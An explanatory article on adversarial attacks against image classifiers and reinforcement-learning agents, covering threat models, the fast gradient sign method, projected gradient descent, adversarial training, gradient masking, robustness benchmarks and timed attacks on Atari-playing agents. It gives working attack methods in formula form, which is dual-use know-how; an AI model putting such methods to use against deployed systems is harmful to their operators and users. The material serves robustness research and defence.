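# Adversarial attacks on neural networks and reinforcement-learning agents, and the case for fault tolerance

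## What counts as an agent, an attack and a fault?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by controlling something the model depends on, most often its input. The best-known attacks target neural networks that classify images, where a change too small for a person to notice can make the network name the wrong object. Neural networks also control agents, which are programs or robots that act repeatedly in an environment. A common way to train an agent is reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. An agent controlled by a neural network is vulnerable to the same kinds of attack as the network. It is also vulnerable in other ways because it acts over time and often alongside other agents, some of which may be hostile or broken.

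A warehouse robot might navigate by camera, fetch shelves, and work with a partner robot on loads too heavy for one machine. Someone could tamper with the camera image so that the robot misreads the aisle ahead, a hostile robot could block its path, or the partner's battery could die halfway through a lift. Each of these would reduce deliveries, but only the tampering is an attack on the robot's input, and the dead battery is a fault rather than an attack.

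### Networks and gradients

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. The input is a list of numbers $x$, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera frame, and it passes through a series of layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the output of layer $l$ as

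$$h_l = f_l(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ is the previous layer's output (the first layer takes $x$ itself), the matrix $W_l$ and the vector $b_l$ hold the weights, and $f_l$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the warehouse robot, the last layer might produce one score for each possible move.

Training minimizes a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on its examples. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. The training program moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times on small batches of data. An adversary can use the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input $x$, which shows which pixels to change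 slightly, and in which direction, to make the output worse.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model called a Markov decision process. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which for the warehouse means the position of every robot and shelf. The agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, perhaps 1 for a delivery and a small penalty for a collision. The return is the sum of all these rewards, with later ones counting for less:

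$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery ten steps away is worth about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the expected return. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An adversary can also use $Q_\pi$, because the action with the lowest value is the single mistake that would reduce the agent's expected return the most.

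The robot observes the warehouse only through its camera, so an attack can change either the observation or the state of the warehouse itself. Altering the camera image changes only the observation, and the policy then responds to a false view of the warehouse. If an attacker blocks an aisle instead, the state changes and the camera shows the blockage correctly. Wu and colleagues point out that an attack on an agent may take several steps to cause harm, whereas a misclassified photograph is wrong immediately.

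### Games with several agents

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953 and Michael Littman in 1994. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it by a set of players $\mathcal{N}$, a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^i$ for each player $i$, a transition function $\mathcal{P}$, a reward $R^i$ for each player and a discount factor $\gamma$. All players act at once, and their choices form a joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for each state and joint action. Player $i$'s value, $V^i_{\pi^i, \pi^{-i}}(s)$, depends on its own policy $\pi^i$ and on the other players' policies, written $\pi^{-i}$.

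A best response is a policy that gives player $i$ the highest value while the other players' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every player's policy is a best response to the rest, so that for every player $i$, state $s$ and alternative policy $\pi^i$

$$V^i_{\pi^{i,*}, \pi^{-i,*}}(s) \ge V^i_{\pi^i, \pi^{-i,*}}(s)$$

An attack through behaviour is also based on best response. Once a victim's policy is fixed after training, an adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment and train against it with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning.

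The meaning of "hostile co-player" depends on the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent that drives down the victim's return is playing well. Zhang and colleagues note that an equilibrium policy in such a game gives the best worst-case return. If some opponent can push the victim below that level, training did not reach the equilibrium.

In a fully cooperative game, all players share one reward, $R^1 = R^2 = \dots = R^N$, which rules out a hostile player. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) observe in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-agent learning systems, that the usual formal model of a team with partial observations cannot represent an adversary because it gives every member the same reward. An equilibrium guarantees that no player gains by changing its own policy, but it does not limit how much a player loses when a teammate changes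 policy.

For example, suppose a team of two robots gets a reward of 10 for a heavy load if both lift it and nothing if only one tries, while each light load takes one robot and gives a reward of 2. Lifting the heavy load together is a Nash equilibrium, since either robot would cut the team's reward from 10 to 2 by switching to a light load. But if one robot's battery dies, the team gets nothing if the other keeps trying to lift the heavy load, and 2 if it switches to a light one.

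Many real settings mix cooperative and competitive games. Two teams may compete while the members of each cooperate. A warehouse with a saboteur's robot on the floor is similar.

### What an adversary can touch

A threat model specifies what the adversary knows, what it can change and what it wants. The aim may be narrow, such as forcing a particular turn or steering the robot to one corner, or it may be a general loss of reward, which is the largest group in the survey by Standen and colleagues.

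The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), separates attacks during training from attacks on a deployed model. In a poisoning attack, which happens during training, the adversary inserts or changes training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the model learns the wrong thing. Against reinforcement learning, an adversary can also corrupt the rewards or environment the agent learns from. Everything that follows concerns attacks on trained policies, in which the adversary does not change the weights.

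Standen and colleagues sort attacks by where the adversary gets in. The most common target is the victim's observations, which an attacker can alter by breaking into a sensor or by changing how something in the scene looks. The victim's own policy then picks a bad action. Wu and colleagues likewise find that most attacks on reinforcement-learning agents alter how the agent perceives the state, while far fewer target actions or rewards.

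An adversary may instead distort the action on its way from the policy to the motors, so that the network outputs "left" and the wheels turn right. The wrong move is harmful in itself, and it may also leave the robot in a situation its training never covered. A falling win rate doesn't distinguish these harms, so Standen and colleagues suggest measuring regret, the gap between the action the agent took and the best one available in hindsight. Regret at the moment of the attack would measure the harm from the forced move, and regret over the following steps would measure how badly the agent recovers.

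When agents communicate, an adversary can also attack their messages. It can intercept and alter a message or, if it is on the network, send false ones. Sending false messages requires no interception, but an altered message comes from a trusted source. The messages that trained agents exchange may mean nothing to a human reader, so the adversary has little reason to keep its changes small. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) treats messages as part of the policy's input and assumes that the victim cannot know which are false. The 2023 survey found only two papers on altered messages and two on false ones. Standen, Kim and Szabo later developed ways to choose which agent and which messages to attack, in *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026). Their methods made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios they tried.

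The last route needs no access to the victim. An adversarial policy is a policy trained to make a fixed victim fail by acting in the environment they share. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) stresses that the attacker has to control only its own actions. The hostile robot in the aisle makes only moves the warehouse permits, and never tampers with the victim's camera, motors or radio. A hijacked teammate can do the same. Standen and colleagues, who class these attacks as "natural adversarial examples", rate them the most feasible, the hardest to find and the least effective. That rating is their opinion, and they ran no experiment to compare the routes.

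Attacks on observations and attacks on actions overlap somewhat. A message between agents is an action for the sender and an observation for the receiver, and tampering with an agent's observations is often an indirect way to change its actions.

### What an adversary knows, and how much it may change

A white-box attack uses the victim's weights. NIST defines the term more broadly, as an attack by someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and concedes that this is a very strong assumption. White-box attacks are still worth studying because they test a system against the worst case. A black-box attack does not use the weights, though the adversary may be able to feed inputs to the victim and observe its outputs.

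Black-box attackers often train a surrogate network to imitate the victim, using records of what the victim observed and did. They then compute an attack from the surrogate's gradients and rely on it also working against the victim. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks the kinds of access from most to least plausible: observations alone, observations paired with actions, and the victim's weights. Someone who taps the robot's video feed has the observations. To train a surrogate, they must also log the robot's wheel commands, and to get the weights, they must copy its software.

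The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the adversary is allowed. If $x$ is the true image and $x'$ the altered one, the constraint is

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

and everything depends on how one measures size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a small budget permits a faint shift across the whole picture. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. The $\ell_0$ measure counts how many pixels changed at all, however much each one changed. A bright sticker on a shelf is small by $\ell_0$ and enormous by $\ell_\infty$, which is why a claim about "small" perturbations means little until one knows the norm. No budget of this sort applies to the hostile robot in the aisle. It alters no input directly, and only the rules and physics of the warehouse limit what it can do.

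### Robustness and fault tolerance

Robustness, in the sense used here, means that performance holds up under attack. NIST uses the word in much the same way, for the ability to withstand attacks, and leaves failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, out of its scope. Wu and colleagues give the usual formal version:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\pi, \delta)$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the disturbances under consideration, and $J(\pi, \delta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under disturbance $\delta$. The designer looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over $\Delta$. Any claim of robustness is therefore relative to $\Delta$, and a robot that tolerates camera noise up to some $\epsilon$ may be unable to cope with a blocked aisle.

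A system is fault-tolerant if, as a whole, it keeps working acceptably when some of its members fail. A fault is any departure of an agent from its intended policy, whether through breakdown, attack or changed incentives. In the worst case, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault, the faulty agent may do anything. The literature on learning agents does not always distinguish robustness from fault tolerance. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, describe learning alongside "malicious/adversarial or failed/dysfunctional" agents as a single goal. But a robustness test attacks a robot and measures how much worse that robot performs, while a fault-tolerance test measures how well the team still performs after a member has failed.

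A system can be adversarially robust or fault-tolerant without being both. Robots that no altered image can fool may still stand idle when a partner's battery dies. A warehouse with plenty of spare robots may deliver nearly everything even if each robot is easy to fool, as long as the adversary can't fool them all at once.

Caution reduces reward in both cases, as in the example of the two loads. A robot that plans for the worst its partner could do will always fetch light loads, and a pair of such robots earns 4 when it could have earned 10. Suppose instead that a robot maximizes expected reward and that its partner lifts whenever the partner is working. If $p$ is the chance that the partner has failed, the robot does better to lift as long as $10(1-p) > 2$, that is, as long as $p$ is below 80%. Ideally, the robots would lift together by default, and if one stopped, the other would switch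 to light loads. To do that, the surviving robot has to detect the failure and have a policy for working alone.

An attack that succeeds against one robot becomes a fault for its partner. If a doctored image makes the first robot drive into a wall, the partner waiting at the heavy load is left without help, just as it would be if the first robot's battery had died.

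## How were adversarial examples discovered, and why do they exist?

People were deceiving classifiers, the programs that sort inputs into categories, well before 2013. Spam filters scored emails by their words, so spammers misspelled suspicious words and added harmless ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) modelled this as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, and worked out the spammer's best changes and a filter that anticipates them. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio et al., 2013) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors, some of which were neural networks. Later that year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that leading image classifiers could also be fooled by changes that a person would hardly notice.

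### The smallest change that fools a network

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way. To make one, they took an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output $l$:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

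The last condition is a box constraint, which keeps every pixel within the valid range. The condition on the label is harder to work with, because a label either changes or doesn't, and so gives no gradient to follow. They replaced it with the network's loss for the label $l$, which falls smoothly as the network gets closer to choosing $l$:

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

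The constant $c$ sets the weight given to the size of the change. They solved this problem with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimization method, and searched over $c$ for the smallest change that still produced the wrong label. L-BFGS can miss the best solution, so a smaller change may exist.

They applied it to AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, with "ostrich" as one target. They picked the photographs for their illustration at random, and AlexNet labelled every altered one an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065, and they had to magnify the differences tenfold to show them in print. They report finding an adversarial example for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

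The measurements come mostly from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels square. For these $n = 784$ pixels, they defined distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

A network with two hidden layers of 200 units each misclassified only 1.54% of ordinary test digits, but adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.065 cut its accuracy on the training digits from 100% to 0%. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently at random, does far less harm. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about fifteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly.

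One of the simpler classifiers, a linear one trained with a very strong penalty on large weights, was harder to fool. A distortion of 0.14 was needed to bring its accuracy to zero, but it also misclassified 20% of the unaltered test digits.

### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. To test whether this depends on shared training data, Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half, then trained a third network with the same design as the first on the other half. They altered test digits until the first network misclassified all of them, and gave the altered digits to the other two.

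| Change to the test digits | Error of the network with a different design, trained on the same half | Error of the network with the same design, trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, size 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |

The original attack transferred only weakly to the network trained on different digits. Enlarging the same changes raised its success rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

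Transfer is also uneven. In another test, all the networks were trained on the same digits. Examples made for a network with 200 units per layer fooled one with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, but examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. So the success of a black-box attack through a surrogate network probably varies a good deal with the choice of surrogate.

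### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny "pockets" of the input space. Each pocket would be too improbable to turn up in a test set, but there would be so many that almost every image had one nearby. They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch a small difference between two inputs. If layer $k$ stretches a difference by at most $L_k$, the whole network stretches it by at most $L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K$, which is about 790,000 for AlexNet's eight main layers. They point out that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would guarantee that there are none nearby. The bound also doesn't explain transfer.

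A simpler account came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier computes a score $w^\top x$, in which each input has one weight. An adversary adds a perturbation $\eta$, and may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The score becomes

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

The added term is a sum of products $w_i \eta_i$. Each product is largest when $\eta_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ and the full size $\epsilon$, so the best choice is $\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$. If there are $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to $n$, even though each input changes by only $\epsilon$.

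A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and the adversary moves each input by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score shifts by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If a classifier converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 5.9 in the score can raise the probability from 5% to 95%. If the signs are random instead of aligned, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01/255 \approx 0.015$. Both perturbations change every input by the same amount, but the aligned one has nearly 400 times the effect.

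A deep network isn't linear, but for small changes its loss $J$ is roughly so:

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. The gradient now takes the place of $w$, and the same argument gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This method needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas L-BFGS needs many. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them readable. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

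The success of such a crude method is evidence that networks behave almost linearly near their inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ along the attack direction for one digit, the network's scores for each class followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. Broad regions of error fit the transfer results better than tiny pockets do, since separately trained networks would be unlikely to have pockets in the same places. When a linear classifier and the deep one both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers concede that linearity doesn't account for every mistake.

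"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the idea that adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, which combining several networks would cancel out. An ensemble of twelve networks, trained from different random starting points, had an error rate of 91.1% on examples designed against the whole ensemble, and still 87.9% on examples designed against just one member. Backup robots that run similar networks may therefore all misread the same adversarial sticker.

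### Fragile features and high-dimensional geometry

The linear account explains how many small changes add up, but not why training gives a network weights that are so easy to exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the data. Images contain patterns that predict the correct label but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training for accuracy alone rewards a network for using them.

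To test this, they altered training images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then labeled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified unaltered test images far better than chance. It could only have learned to do this from the alterations, which must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for classification. This also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data will pick up the same fragile patterns. The experiment shows that some adversarial changes work this way, though not that all of them do.

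Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from geometry instead. For each class $c$ they consider all the inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D \mid p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

They collected members of this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. They estimated how many dimensions the set fills using the participation ratio, $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples in direction $j$. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$.

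The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. For an undefended network, the set of images it confidently classified as a given class, such as "cat" or "truck", had about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole image space lies close to any image, so a small change should be enough to move an image into it.

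Their simplified model, which treats the set as an ellipsoid, only partly supports the argument. As the ellipsoid's dimension grows, the expected squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50, which is the direction the argument predicts. But the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10, a change of at most 8/255 per value, allows a squared distance of only about 3.

The measurements on real networks are stronger evidence. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had lower-dimensional sets that were farther from random images. Even for the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the 90% confidence threshold. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly, so a high threshold could shrink the set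 more for those networks. They also found that samples from the set looked like recognizable animals only in the most robust networks, and only for the classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions. Making networks more human-like in general may not be enough to make them robust, though. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 benchmarks and found only a weak overall correlation between similarity to human vision and adversarial robustness.

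These explanations are compatible, since a network could rely on fragile patterns, respond to them almost linearly, and as a result confidently assign most possible inputs to a class. The relabelling experiment is the best evidence about the cause because it tested how changing the training data affected a new network.

### Training on attacks

If ordinary training produces these weaknesses, an obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples. Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea its standard form. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as

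$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains every perturbation within the budget. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Adversarial training of agents has the same structure, with return in place of loss.

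Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a random perturbation $\delta^0$ within the budget and repeats the step

$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step is a small fast gradient sign attack of size $\alpha$, which raises the loss. (The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.) The projection, $\text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$, then brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it. For example, if the limit is 8/255 and $\alpha$ is 2/255, a step could take a pixel's total change from 7/255 to 9/255, and the projection would reduce it to 8/255. The attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow curves in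 the loss.

Training with the one-step attack takes less computation but is riskier. Goodfellow and colleagues had used it on MNIST to cut their network's error on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error at 86% or more. But their test used the same kind of one-step attack as the training, and a network can become resistant to that attack while still failing against stronger ones. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a case in which training with one-step attacks of size 12/255 gave a CIFAR-10 network 80.23% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under a stronger set of attacks.

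Multi-step training is more reliable, but according to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Faster methods have improved. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes one that collapsed in half its runs without a safeguard. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed and accuracy under attack averaged 50.45%, though a multi-step method still did better.

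### Why many defences failed

An attack can fail because the network is robust, or because the attack is badly suited to it. Many published defences interfered with the gradient, for example by adding a step that has no useful derivative. Gradient-based attacks then searched in the wrong directions and failed, although adversarial examples still existed close to the original inputs. This effect, called gradient masking, can make a vulnerable network look robust.

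The CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, includes four published defences that classify between 89% and 94% of clean images correctly, but 1.35% or less under attack. Another defence, *k*-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change of input can abruptly change which outputs remain. Its accuracy was 18.50% under the leaderboard's standard attacks, and fell to 7.40% when testers added 30 restarts of Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradient.

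A convincing test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed specifically against the defended network by someone who knows how the defence works. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who also recommend using varied attacks and checking that each has run long enough to converge. Designers who try to follow such advice can still miss a weakness. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

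RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that results are comparable. The set consists of two versions of projected gradient descent, Square Attack, and an attack that looks for the nearest misclassified point. Because AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence, the leaderboard also records the lowest accuracy demonstrated for each model. One model's accuracy fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% when attackers replaced a part of the network that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation. Another model's fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers transferred examples from the network it was based on. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, since a better attack could still lower it.

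### Image classifiers in 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' best model led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The table compares the model with earlier networks and with the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, which uses a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. "Robust" means accuracy when the adversary may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

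| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, leading model | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to almost 74%. But the best model still loses 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and the best model on CIFAR-100 loses nearly 33.

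Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images, and the table understates the gap because its undefended network is not the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. The best undefended accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.50%, nearly 6 points above that of Bartoldson and colleagues' model. Compared with undefended networks of the same or similar design, robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

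Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap with human performance under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. They fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with present methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

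Some of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. Based on their answers, the researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or made it look like a different one. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. The human estimate is rough because it relies on only three people, all from the research team, but the model is still well behind.

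All these scores are for attacks that stay within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, which a sticker on a shelf would exceed. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard against attacks under several norms and reported an average gap of 23.5 points in the worst case.

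## How do small changes to what an agent sees defeat it?

An agent that plays a video game from the screen can use much the same network as an image classifier, but the network scores actions instead of labels. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that attacks on classifiers also work on such agents with very little adapting. A game also gives the adversary choices that a single photograph doesn't, such as when to attack and where to steer the agent next.

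### From labels to actions

An attack on a classifier raises the loss for the correct label, but a game frame has no correct label. Huang and colleagues used the policy's own preferred action instead, which assumes that the policy plays well. If $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ when it sees image $x$, and $a^*$ is its most probable action, the loss is

$$J(x) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$$

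Applying the fast gradient sign method to this loss makes the preferred action less likely.

This doesn't work directly on a deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates $Q(x,a)$ for every action and always takes the action with the highest value. A minute change to the image almost never changes which action comes out highest, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues got around this by converting the values into probabilities with the softmax function:

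$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}$$

These probabilities change smoothly with the image, so the adversary can use their gradient to compute the perturbation. The victim does not use them and still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The researchers attacked agents playing the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and with TRPO and A3C, two methods that adjust a policy's action probabilities directly. Each agent saw the last four frames in greyscale, at 84 by 84 pixels with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers. For each game and training method, the researchers trained five policies from different random starting weights, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged the scores over ten games.

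The attacks lowered scores in every game and for every training method. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001, the score often fell by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so converting the altered frames to that format makes them identical to the originals.

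Huang and colleagues also tried two other norms, scaled to the same $\epsilon$. For an input of $d$ numbers, the three limits were

$$\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert \eta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt{d}, \qquad \lVert \eta \rVert_1 \le \epsilon d$$

The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $d = 28{,}224$, this sum can be at most about 28, enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the $\ell_1$ attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Attacks under the $\ell_1$ limit did the most damage at a given $\epsilon$. The scaling partly explains this, because every perturbation that satisfies the $\ell_\infty$ limit also satisfies the other two, so the $\ell_1$ adversary has more perturbations to choose from.

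The researchers simulated an attacker who lacks the victim's weights by computing perturbations on one policy and applying them to another. In the easier test, both policies were trained with the same method but from different random starting weights. In the harder one, the training methods also differed. The attacks became weaker as the adversary knew less, but in most games they lowered the score significantly even across training methods. The $\ell_1$ attacks transferred best, and for most combinations of game and method they did nearly as much damage as attacks that used the victim's own weights. In both tests, however, the adversary could train its own policy on the same game, whereas someone attacking a warehouse robot may have no copy of the warehouse to train in.

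### Choosing when to attack

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame, but many frames hardly matter. In Pong, the paddle can move either way without harm while the ball is far away, but one wrong move just before the ball arrives can lose the point. In a game of $L$ steps, there are $2^L$ ways to choose which frames to attack. That is too many to try, so researchers looked for signals that indicate which frames are important.

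Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used an A3C agent's value function to decide when to attack it in Pong. The value is high when the agent is close to scoring, and they perturbed a frame only when the estimated value of the original frame exceeded 1.4. This perturbed about 120 frames per game and was very effective, while perturbing every tenth frame changed about 125 and did much less harm.

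They also reduced the computation an attack requires by computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it in between. This was as effective as computing one for every frame. A perturbation can therefore remain harmful as the scene changes, at least for ten frames of a game with a plain, fixed background. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent, while gradient-based perturbations succeeded at much smaller sizes.

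Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the policy's own preferences as the signal. They measured the gap between its most and least probable actions:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

A well-trained agent should have a strong preference when the choice of action matters, so the adversary attacks only when $c(s)$, which measures that preference, reaches a threshold. For a DQN, Lin and colleagues computed $c(s)$ after applying the softmax function to the Q-values. When the adversary attacks, it looks for a perturbation that makes the agent take its lowest-rated action. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much, on average, as attacking every step. Lin and colleagues argue that attacking less often makes detection less likely, though they did not test the attack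 against a detector.

A high value means the agent has a lot to lose, whereas a large gap means that, by the agent's estimate, its choice of action matters. A robot about to complete a delivery may have a high value even on a straight, empty aisle where small steering errors do no harm.

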